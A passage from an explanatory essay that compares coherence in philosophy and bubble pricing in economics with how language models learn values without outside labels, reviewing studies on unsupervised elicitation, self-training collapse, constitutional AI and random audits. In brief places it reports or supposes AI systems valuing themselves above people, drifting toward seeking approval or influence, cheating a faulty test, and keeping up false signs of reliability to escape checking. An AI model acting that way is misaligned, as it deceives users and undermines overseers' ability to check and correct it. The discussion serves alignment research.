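A similar problem arises in the theory of knowledge for coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by supporting one another. The isolation objection is that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly without any contact with the world, as the events in a novel can. The alternative-systems objection is that any coherent set of beliefs has rivals that are just as coherent and contradict it, so coherence can't settle which to hold. This resembles the indeterminacy of a pure bubble's price, but only by analogy, because no pricing equation governs beliefs.

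The standard example of coherent but bad values is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, an emperor whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the facts and makes no errors of reasoning. His utility function is the negative of one that values only preventing suffering, so if a person with that function is coherent, Caligula is too.

Sharon Street has defended a constructivist view of value, on which what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, and there is no further fact for those values to match. She accepts that a coherent Caligula would therefore have reason to torture people. She argues that this sounds absurd mainly because we picture a human emperor, whose other attachments would conflict with his cruelty, while a truly coherent Caligula would be very alien.

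If constructivists are right, the isolation objection doesn't apply to values, because a coherent set of values isn't missing anything. But this gives Caligula's subjects no reason to trust him, and they can still oppose him based on their own values. People deciding whether to trust an AI system are in the same position, and they can't count on it having the mixed attachments of a human being.

Constructivism also has to specify which coherent values belong to a person whose present values conflict. For example, someone might be torn between devotion to family and equal concern for everyone. Reading one persuasive book first might lead them to put family first, while starting with another might lead them to equal concern. Both outcomes are coherent, and each looks like a mistake from the standpoint of the other. A constructivist who calls one reading order proper can't defend it by saying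 that it leads to the correct values.

London and Mohseni prove a narrower result about reflection. In their example, a tree grower and a baker both want the same rare orange, and each thinks that sharing it is no better than fighting over it. They then consider what they want it for, and realize that the grower wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the grower values an unspecified division at 5 because it is equally likely to bring the seeds (worth 10) or the rind (worth 0). Once the grower sees the difference, the grower can propose the division worth 10, which the baker also likes best.

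According to the single-agent theorem, an agent should, under fairly general conditions, expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. But this gain is judged by the agent's own values, so Caligula could also expect to benefit from working out more precisely which kinds of suffering he wants.

### When agreement is evidence

The best defence of coherence starts from judgements that already have some credibility. The philosopher C. I. Lewis compared them to witnesses who are individually unreliable but tell the same story. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each of three witnesses names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names someone, that person is 30% likely to be guilty. If all three independently name the same person, the probability rises to 86%.

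Two changes remove the effect. If each witness is right only 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the probability stays at 10% no matter how many agree. If two of them just repeat the first, the probability stays at 30%.

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, from 1971, has people revise their moral principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Whether this produces good values depends on whether the judgements had some credibility to begin with, which philosophers dispute. It is clearer that a language model's judgements about what people value are better than guesses, because they come from human writing. But the same parameters produce all of these judgements, so they are not independent, and an error in the parameters can appear in every answer.

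### Procedures that need no correct answer

Some theorists have designed ways to choose values without assuming that a correct set exists. In their book *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms consider people who can't compare their utilities because each measures on a private scale. Each person judges how much one side has at stake relative to the other, and they take turns moving towards each other's figure until they agree. The result is a convention that could have been different.

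Suppose Ann and Bea both want the larger bedroom in a shared flat. Ann thinks she has twice as much at stake as Bea, while Bea thinks Ann has 0.2 times as much. They take turns moving their own figure halfway towards the other's until the two figures converge. If Ann moves first, they settle on 0.8, which is below 1, so Bea gets the room. If Bea moves first, they settle on 1.4, and Ann gets it. The arithmetic is the same as for the two reward-free states with γ = 1, where the order of the updates determined the shared value.

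In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values will change should decide by averaging the values of their past, present and future selves, giving more weight to the selves they are more closely connected to. Past selves gain weight from the sacrifices they made, and future selves from the beliefs and hopes they will share with the present self. The person deciding still has to set the weights, and different weights can favour different options, as with Raiffa's choice between Harvard and Columbia.

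In Abram Demski's proposal, AI systems assess one another. People first describe several groups of systems that they expect to behave safely on a task. Systems drawn at random from these groups then propose new groups and judge one another's proposals. At each step, the procedure picks at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the best, because the highest-scoring option often exploits a flaw in the scoring. The process repeats until the groups stop changing, though people can restart it later if values shift.

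Each of these procedures can work without a correct answer, but it needs a starting point, such as first estimates, weights or an initial group of systems. A bad starting point can still lead to agreement. For example, two people inclined to rob a bank could reach a convention about how to share the money. Demski's proposal has the most protection against bad starting points, because people choose the systems it begins with.

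### Looking for truth through consistency

Coherence is easier to test on facts, where researchers can check the answers afterwards. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, uses this to search for what a language model knows. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, gives the texts probabilities p and q of being true. Without using any answers, training adjusts the probe to minimise

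[p − (1 − q)]² + [min(p, q)]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term is zero when one of them is 0, which stops the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this condition doesn't single out truth. For any property that a question may have, such as an even number of letters, a probe can output p = 1 and q = 0 for questions that have it, and p = 0 and q = 1 for the rest. Both terms are then zero for every question, so the probe is perfectly consistent. A set of answers can therefore be perfectly consistent and entirely wrong, as with majority voting. Even when the search finds the right distinction,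 it can't determine which side is "true", so researchers pick the side that agrees with known answers more than half the time. The medical system and its negative had the same ambiguity.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they gave film reviews to a model called Chinchilla, and the probe was meant to separate positive reviews from negative ones. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes instead detected the added word perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion.

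So the search finds whichever consistent feature is most prominent in the model's internal activity, and that prominence is the anchor. Nobody would add "Banana" to real data, but a widespread human opinion could easily be more prominent there than the truth.

### A model that labels its own examples

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a set of claims true or false so that each label is easy to predict from the others. The score of a set of labels is

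α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The language model supplies the probabilities. The search begins with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes even if it falls, though less often as the search goes on.

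Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. A model avoids contradiction whether it calls honesty and correct code more harmless or lying and cheating more harmless. Honesty and correct code score higher only because the model has already learned what people mean by "harmless".

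The researchers then trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on correct labels or on labels from human workers.

| Task | Model's own labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising common falsehoods | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
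| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People scored only about 60% on the blog posts. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

One task was designed to make the method fail. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun counted as better, but the model had no information about this rule. The model did no better than guessing.

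#### Later tests

Much of the success comes from showing the model any examples at all, probably because they make the task clearer. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave models a few examples with random labels, which closed 53–93% of the gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones. Removing contradictions and reusing the model's predictions as new examples closed 83–100% of the gap. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 raised accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points when the labels were correct, but mostly brought no further gain when the labels were the model's own.

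Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method. On the task of choosing the better answer, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, before it had labelled 256 examples. Without correct answers, a developer couldn't have known when to stop. For the result on common falsehoods, the check for contradictions used the correct labels to determine which answers had to agree, so that result relied on some external feedback.

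Harder tests produced the failures that Farquhar and colleagues had predicted. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several related methods, including the simpler one that reuses predictions. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

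One of these tests, by Canavan and colleagues, mixed maths solutions with claims about what politics ought to achieve, on which there is no agreement. A good method would assign high confidence to the maths labels and low confidence to the political ones, but every unsupervised method assigned about the same confidence to both. High confidence in a moral label is therefore poor evidence that the question has a settled answer.

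In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied Wen and colleagues' method to moral judgements. On a collection of everyday questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the method's labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models tested. On a second collection, Llama 3.1 8B reached 86% on common-sense morality but only 60% on comparing how pleasant two situations were.

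"Accurate" here means that the labels matched those of crowd workers, who for the second collection were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The experiment is good evidence that models learn common moral opinions from text and that a search for coherence can recover them. It can't show that those opinions are right, or that people elsewhere share them.

### Coherent preferences that nobody chose

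A language model may also develop coherent preferences without anyone searching for them. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, had models choose between outcomes in many scenarios and tested whether the choices fitted a single utility function. The fit improved as models became more capable. Some preferences were unwelcome, including cases where models valued themselves above people. If this is right, bad values can become more coherent without becoming better.

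Researchers dispute what such tests measure. If a model has to choose between two options and can't answer that it has no preference, a faint leaning may look like a settled value. If a model always picks the first option, asking every question in both orders and averaging the answers will show perfect indifference, which is a coherent preference, even though the model never compared the outcomes. A model's stated choices may also differ from its actions. These doubts weaken claims about particular preferences more than they weaken the overall trend toward consistency in more capable models, since random answers alone would not produce that trend.

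#### How tidying values can change them

Making values more coherent can also change values that were acceptable before. Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes how an agent may come to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose followers start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

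Making a set of values more coherent means trading off simplicity, which favours one broad value over many narrow ones, against conservatism, which favours keeping the values one already has. Utilitarians give up some strong intuitions for simplicity, but people rarely feel any need to systematise their taste in food.

Several broad values can fit the same narrow ones, which is a problem for alignment. Suppose an assistant has learned to be polite, to answer correctly and to admit its mistakes, and that users always approved. "Help people" and "win people's approval" both fit this record. They would lead to different behaviour only when a lie would please somebody, and the record contains no such case. In Ngo's examples, an AI that values obedience and human morality might come to value what people would want under ideal conditions, while one that values emotional connection and appearing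 trustworthy might come to value influence over people.

Ngo also considers an AI that values high reward for its own sake. That value becomes hard to interpret once training stops, because there is no longer any reward to pursue. Ngo expects further systematising to push such an AI towards goals that still make sense without feedback, and these could be good or bad. Values can also become narrower. If an AI values resources in general but trains only where money is useful, it may end up valuing just money. The essay is conjecture and doesn't report experimental results.

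### What coherence can bring out

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model becomes more accurate without any labels, the supervision comes from its earlier training. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. Maximising coherence resembles sharpening a model towards its most probable answers, except that it applies to many questions jointly.

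In their example, a model assigns a 30% chance to a person putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other four combinations pair mustard or some other sauce on burgers with ketchup or some other sauce on fries, and each has a 17.5% chance. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, so it is the most coherent answer.

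The result depends entirely on the model's starting probabilities. If the model gave mayonnaise on both a 16% chance and the other four combinations 21% each, mayonnaise on both would be the least coherent of the five. Qiu and colleagues prove a related theorem for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Methods that favour answers with high probability under some starting model have the best guarantee when that model is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. The guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy in bad cases, and they acknowledge that another method could do better in typical cases.

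Their experiments are small but fit this account. A model with a billion parameters repeatedly answered 100 school maths problems while seeing its current answers to other problems. In the best setting, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy on separate problems also rose, from roughly 30% to 40%. An early version in which each round relied only on the latest answers sometimes collapsed, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the original model.

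Coherence also helped detect some deliberate errors. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard maths problems and wrong ones designed to convince. A much smaller model, judging solutions one at a time, tended to rate the wrong ones higher. But the honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable, and a score based on this separated honest solutions from wrong ones much better. The score might still fail to detect a deceiver whose false answers were consistent with one another.

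The small model could recognise this pattern because it had already learned some mathematics. Similarly, a model that has read a lot about honesty can use coherence to apply the idea more consistently, but it can't learn from coherence that somebody likes poems about the sun.

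## How much outside contact is enough to fix values?

A single honest answer could tell a model that somebody likes poems about the sun. Outside feedback takes time and money, so it matters how little a learner needs. Economists similarly ask how much real backing a currency needs before its value is determined.

### A promise that nobody uses

In a speculative hyperinflation, fiat money loses all its value simply because people expect it to, even if the government prints no more of it. *Revisiting speculative hyperinflations in monetary models* (Obstfeld and Rogoff, 2021) defends the pair's 1980s result that a government can rule out such a collapse by promising to exchange money for a very small amount of goods. Neither the promise nor the amount has to be certain.

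The small economy with endowments of 3 and 1 shows how this works. Suppose the government promises that the money stock will always buy at least, say, 0.01 units of food per young person. If young people expect money to be worth m next period, it is worth 3m/(1 + 2m) today. They can expect at least 0.01, so money is worth at least about 0.03 today. This is true in every period, so they can expect at least about 0.03 next period, which makes money worth at least about 0.08 today. Repeating the argument raises the minimum towards 1, just as forecasts based on the past rose from 0.01 towards 1. Paths above 1 are impossible, so money must be worth exactly 1. A promise of 0.0001 leads to the same conclusion after four or five more steps.

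Nobody takes up the government's offer, because the market pays a hundred times as much. The promise only rules out the paths on which money gradually loses its value. People's wish to save for old age, rather than the promise, determines the remaining value of 1.

The economist John Cochrane objected that people could hand in all their notes at the promised price and then live without money. Obstfeld and Rogoff reply that the promise would still hold the next day, so anyone who had kept a note could sell it. They argue that Cochrane's outcome requires the extra assumption that money is useless to a person if nobody else uses it. Under that assumption, they accept that a collective return to barter is possible in theory, but they think it unlikely because people in real hyperinflations switch to foreign money and a government can require taxes to be paid in its own currency. Their argument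 assumes that the government can always raise enough tax to keep its promise. They also expect other kinds of indeterminacy to remain even when the currency is backed.

A promise to act only when an asset's value falls very low may not be enough if a rival asset is available. *The Fiscal Theory of the Price Level with a Bubble* (Brunnermeier, Merkel and Sannikov, 2023) studies an economy in which people can save in government bonds or in a cryptocoin with no intrinsic value. The government promises to raise taxes to support its bonds if their value falls below a threshold. Even a very low threshold rules out the equilibria in which the bubble on bonds disappears. But if the supply of bonds grows at least as fast as the supply of coins, the two can share the bubble for ever, and the bonds may never fall far enough to trigger the promise. The government then has to promise to act as soon as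 the bonds drop slightly below their full value.

That stronger promise is harder to believe. Brunnermeier and colleagues find that a government unable to bind its successors can still rely on them to rescue bonds that have become almost worthless, because people need a safe way to save, but not to defend the bonds' full value. In both models the government never has to act, but the promise works only if people believe it would.

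### A unique price that is still a bubble

An asset can also have a link to the real economy through the dividends it pays. In *Bubble Necessity Theorem* (2023), Hirano and Toda prove that for some assets every equilibrium contains a bubble. Let G be the growth factor of the economy, G_d the growth factor of the dividends, and R the interest factor that the economy would have without the asset. The condition is:

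R < G_d < G

The proof works by contradiction. If the price equaled the present value of the dividends, it would grow at the rate G_d in the long run, more slowly than the economy. The asset would eventually be too small to affect the interest factor, which would approach R, its value without the asset. But dividends that grow faster than the interest rate have an infinite present value, and no one can pay an infinite price. The price must therefore stay above the present value of the dividends, which keeps the interest rate high enough for that value to be finite.

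Land may meet the condition. If productivity grows faster in industries that use little land, wages rise faster than rents. In one of Hirano and Toda's examples, people buy land out of their wages, so its price keeps up with wages and is higher than the rents alone can justify.

The same two economists use this idea in *Equilibrium Selection in Pure Bubble Models by Dividend Injection* (2023) to choose among the equilibria of money. They attach a small, vanishing dividend to an asset that would otherwise pay nothing. In the economy with endowments of 3 and 1, G is 1 and R is 1/3. Suppose the money stock pays a dividend that starts at 0.01 units of food per young person and shrinks by 10% each period, so that G_d is 0.9. On a path where money fades away, the interest factor approaches 1/3, so discounting multiplies a dividend by about 3 for each period of delay. Each dividend then has about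 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times the present value of the one before. The total is therefore infinite, which rules out every such path and leaves exactly one equilibrium path.

The table compares four invented dividends in this economy. All except the first start at 0.01.

| Dividend | Possible starting prices | Present value of later dividends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Shrinks by 80% each period | 0.015 to 1.001 | 0.0025 to 0.015 |
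| Shrinks by 10% each period | 1.004 only | 0.09 |
| Stays at 0.01 | 1.005 only | 1.005 |

A dividend that shrinks by 80% each period disappears too fast to remove the indeterminacy, because its growth factor of 0.2 is below R. Each of the other two dividends leaves a single price, and the two prices are almost equal. When the dividend is constant, the interest rate settles at about 1%, so a dividend of 0.01 per period forever is worth about 1 and the price has no bubble. When the dividend shrinks by 10% each period, more than nine-tenths of the price is a bubble.

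An anchor can therefore make a valuation unique without making it equal to the asset's fundamental value. People in the third economy can calculate the price exactly, but they learn almost nothing from it about what the asset will pay.

Dividend injection also rules out the bubble that bursts at random, because after the crash the price would have to reflect the dividends alone, and no such equilibrium exists. But Hirano and Toda warn that the method does not always leave a single equilibrium. That result depends on log utility in this example, and in other economies cycles or several bubbly steady states may remain.

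The bubble isn't always necessary in economies that produce goods with machines, even when R < G_d < G. Pham and Toda prove that, under an assumption about how saving responds to interest, the equilibrium is still unique but contains a bubble only if the economy starts with capital above a threshold. Below the threshold, the asset absorbs savings that would have paid for machines, and capital shrinks towards zero. The asset's price then equals its fundamental value while the economy collapses, so a correct price doesn't guarantee a good outcome either.

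### When a small dividend leaves many prices

In other models, even a steady dividend doesn't determine the asset's price. Rabinovich (2017), in *Revisiting Multiplicity of Bubble Equilibria in a Search Model with Posted Prices*, studies people who use a dividend-paying asset to buy a good sold only in whole units, from sellers who set prices before meeting buyers. The asset's price can sustain itself at a high or a low level. If sellers charge high prices, buyers need to carry more value, which raises demand for the asset and makes it expensive. If sellers charge low prices, the asset is cheap.

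For example, suppose the good is worth 10 to a buyer and costs a seller 4 to produce, and the interest rate is 5%. Suppose also that each person holds one unit of the asset and has a 20% chance per period of meeting a suitable seller. These numbers are invented, but the ranges below follow from Rabinovich's formulas for equilibria in which everybody behaves the same way.

| Dividend per period | Value of the dividends | Possible prices of the asset |
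|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 (nobody trades the good), or 3.95 to 8.16 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 5 to 8.8 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 10 only |

The price becomes unique once the dividends are worth at least as much as the good. Buyers can then always afford the good, so what sellers charge no longer affects the demand for the asset. With smaller dividends, the asset's usefulness in trade adds to its price, and how much it adds depends on what everybody expects. (This is not a pure bubble, since the asset has a use besides resale.)

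Small dividends fail in this model even though they never shrink, whereas a vanishing dividend succeeded in the money economy. Money can gradually lose its value there only if people hold certain expectations about the distant future, and dividends that outlast the decline rule out those expectations. Rabinovich's sellers and buyers face a coordination problem in every period, which a small dividend doesn't solve. The result also depends on how they trade, because the equilibrium is unique if the two sides bargain after the seller has seen what the buyer is carrying. So there is no general minimum amount of backing, and the amount needed depends on what else can support a price.

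### Why a small reward does less for a value learner

A small reward does not remove a learner's bubbles, even though a dividend can remove price bubbles and plays the same part in the pricing equation as a reward does in the Bellman equation. The reward changes only the true total of future rewards, and adding any solution of the reward-free equation to that total still gives a solution of the Bellman equation.

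If every state on the endless chain gives a reward of 0.01 and γ is 0.8, the true value of each state is 0.05. But 0.05 + c·0.8^(−n) also satisfies the equation for any c, so there are as many solutions as before. Injecting dividends works in the money economy because interest rates fall as money loses value, which makes the dividends infinitely valuable. A learner's γ stays fixed, so injected dividends are only an analogy for occasional rewards.

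With finitely many states and a discount factor γ below 1, a value learner has a unique self-consistent valuation and needs outside contact only to make it correct. A language model that learns from its own votes has many self-consistent sets of answers, so it needs outside contact both to select one and to make sure it is correct.

### Buying answers where the model is unreliable

For a model trained on majority votes, outside contact can mean paying someone for the correct answers to some questions. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested what makes accuracy collapse in such models. They trained models on majority votes but left out every question on which the vote was wrong. Accuracy stayed stable, so the wrong votes were the main cause of the collapse.

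Some wrong votes do more damage than others. The training program scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues measure the distance between the scores based on the vote and those based on the correct answer. Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and the other three are right. The vote rewards the five and penalizes the three, when it should do the opposite, so the distance is 5.7, the largest possible. If the other three are also wrong, the distance is only 2.8. Obtaining the correct answer would then stop the model from learning a mistake, but all eight attempts would get the same score, so training wouldn't favour a better one.

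Calculating this distance requires the outside answer, so the method predicts it before obtaining one. One small network estimates whether the vote is right, using features such as the spread of answers, their length and the model's internal activity. A second network estimates the distance for questions where the vote is doubtful. The method trains on the votes that look most reliable, obtains outside answers where the predicted distance is largest, and drops the remaining questions. The outside answers also help train the two networks.

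The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for three sizes of Qwen3, with answers bought for 20% of the questions.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus correct answers to a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes, plus correct answers to a selected 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
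| Correct answers to every question | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Selective buying closed 55% to 88% of the gap between votes and full labels. On the smallest model, a 40% budget was enough to match full labels.

Adding correct answers to a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference, because the model kept learning from its wrong votes on the rest. Training on that fifth alone worked better than also using the votes. Wang and colleagues also tried getting the answers with the largest true distance, which requires knowing all the answers in advance. Even this did worse than their method when all the other votes were kept. A large part of the benefit therefore comes from discarding unreliable feedback from inside the loop, not only from adding outside feedback.

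A developer may need more than 20% of the answers. The method is designed to reach the best accuracy at any point in training, and the developer needs more questions with known answers to find that point. The tests also cover mathematics and logic puzzles, where someone can supply a definite answer.

### Checks that need no human labels

Some outside feedback requires no human judgement of individual answers. A compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects code with invalid syntax. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Both are external because their results don't depend on the parameters of the model being trained. Training can change what the model submits, but not whether a given submission passes. He et al. point out that such a checker therefore stays equally reliable as the model improves.

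These checks are useful because confirming a solution is often much easier than finding one. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 24 from 2, 5 and 14 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 2 × 5 + 14 works. Similarly, a program can test a proposed solution to a difficult integral by evaluating it at a few points.

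He and colleagues tested whether a model could check its own answers. They trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown problems. Each model wrote solutions, then was prompted again to say whether a solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward. Both models ended up more accurate than when they were rewarded for confidence. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, as the model found answers that it wrongly judged correct. The verdicts then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising.

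The result depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The smaller base model learned with only one of two checking prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

He et al. classify this self-verification as an external reward because it relies on checking an answer being easier than finding one. But the model in training judges its own answers, so this isn't external feedback in the sense used here. Further training could damage the model's ability to apply the rules of arithmetic, even though the rules themselves don't depend on the model. The experiment shows that self-checking can work well where checking is easy. It provides little evidence about values, because judging whether a plan is good for people may be as hard as making the plan.

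Even a truly external checker verifies only the property it checks. A compiler can accept a program that doesn't do what the customer wanted, and a proof checker can accept a proof of a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. The faulty test in Vaid's experiments was also external, and it rewarded agents for cheating.

### Old models, written rules and slow tests

Developers can also anchor a model to an earlier version of itself by penalizing it for moving away from that version during training. In the earlier example of majority voting with β = 1, the majority answer's probability rose from 0.60 to 0.80 in one update and then kept rising, because each update's penalty was measured from the latest model. If the penalty is always measured from the original model, the probability stays at 0.80 however long training continues. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, the probability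 rises above 0.99 even with this fixed reference.

A frozen reference limits how far the model can drift, but it provides no information about which direction is right. If the majority answer is wrong, the penalty with β = 1 holds accuracy at 20% instead of letting it fall to zero. In practice the limit may be too loose to help. He and colleagues varied four settings, including this penalty, and nearly every choice still ended in decline. A very strong penalty would prevent the decline, but it would also keep the model from learning and preserve its initial mistakes.

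A written document is another possible anchor. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers according to written principles, and its judgments replace human ratings of harmlessness. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are published documents that set out how each company's models should behave. Such a document contains information about what people want, and training a model doesn't change the text.

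However, a judge has to interpret the written principles. Suppose the principle is to choose the more respectful answer, and only one of two answers corrects a user's mistake. The principle doesn't specify whether correcting the user is respectful, so the choice depends on what the judge has learned the word to mean. If the judge is a copy of the model in training, that understanding can drift even though the wording stays the same. A frozen judge avoids this drift, but the model can learn to exploit its fixed misreadings. The government's promise to redeem its money was loosely similar, since the wording was worth nothing without taxes to support it.

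A third approach is to let a learner run and test the results later. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a fast learner that pursues a convenient but possibly misguided internal goal, while a slow outer process removes learners that do badly in reality. For a company, the internal goals are its plans and targets, and the outer test is bankruptcy.

Such a test is hard to cheat for long, but it gives very little information. In Gwern's example, the owners of a business make millions of decisions and learn only whether it goes bankrupt. That is one bit of feedback for all the decisions, and it doesn't show which were wrong. Similarly, a model that has to answer ten yes-or-no questions, and learns only whether all ten answers are right, would need about 500 attempts on average to find the correct set.

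Outer tests work best when they are frequent and their results have clear causes. Gwern contrasts farming, where regular harvests corrected many bad practices, with traditional medicine, where patients often recovered or died regardless of the treatment and useless remedies survived for centuries. Selection also requires successful designs to be copied. Developers can copy a program exactly, whereas companies can't copy what makes them work, so this part of selection should work better for AI systems than for firms.

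The test may still select for the wrong outcome. Bankruptcy, for example, does not eliminate a firm that profits by deceiving its customers. If a single failure could do irreversible harm, a test that works by letting systems fail also comes too late. The overrides in Byrnes's model of the brain act sooner because they correct the learner while it is still running.

### What alignment requires of an anchor

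For alignment, an anchor must carry information about the right values, reach the cases that matter and be hard for the learner to influence. Producing a unique valuation doesn't guarantee any of these, since the random walk had a single valuation even when its end values were badly chosen.

The amount of information a learner needs depends on what it already believes. For the gardening robot, each independent clue of the kind described earlier multiplies the odds of "tidy" by four. A robot with a 30% prior on "tidy" needs one clue to pass 50%, while a robot with a 1% prior needs four.

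Feedback can sometimes affect cases it doesn't directly cover, because training on one problem changes a model's answers to others. But we can't assume this will work for values. The models that Shao and colleagues studied became less safe even though they received reliable feedback about whether their code worked. Similarly, if an assistant's record contains no case where a lie would please somebody, more feedback on cases like these wouldn't show whether it cares about helping people or about their approval.

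Using feedback efficiently can make it easier for a model to influence what gets checked. Wang and colleagues' method decides which answers to request partly from the model's internal activity and the agreement among its attempts. This works when the model is merely mistaken, but a model that gave the same wrong answer every time and showed every sign of reliability could escape checking. Training might even make that pattern more common. Wang and colleagues do not test for this.

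Random checks are less efficient, but the learner can't steer them. Suppose a system takes 50 harmful actions among many thousands, and people inspect a random 2% of everything it does. They have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one harmful action, however the system behaves on the rest. That protection still depends on the inspectors recognising the harm.
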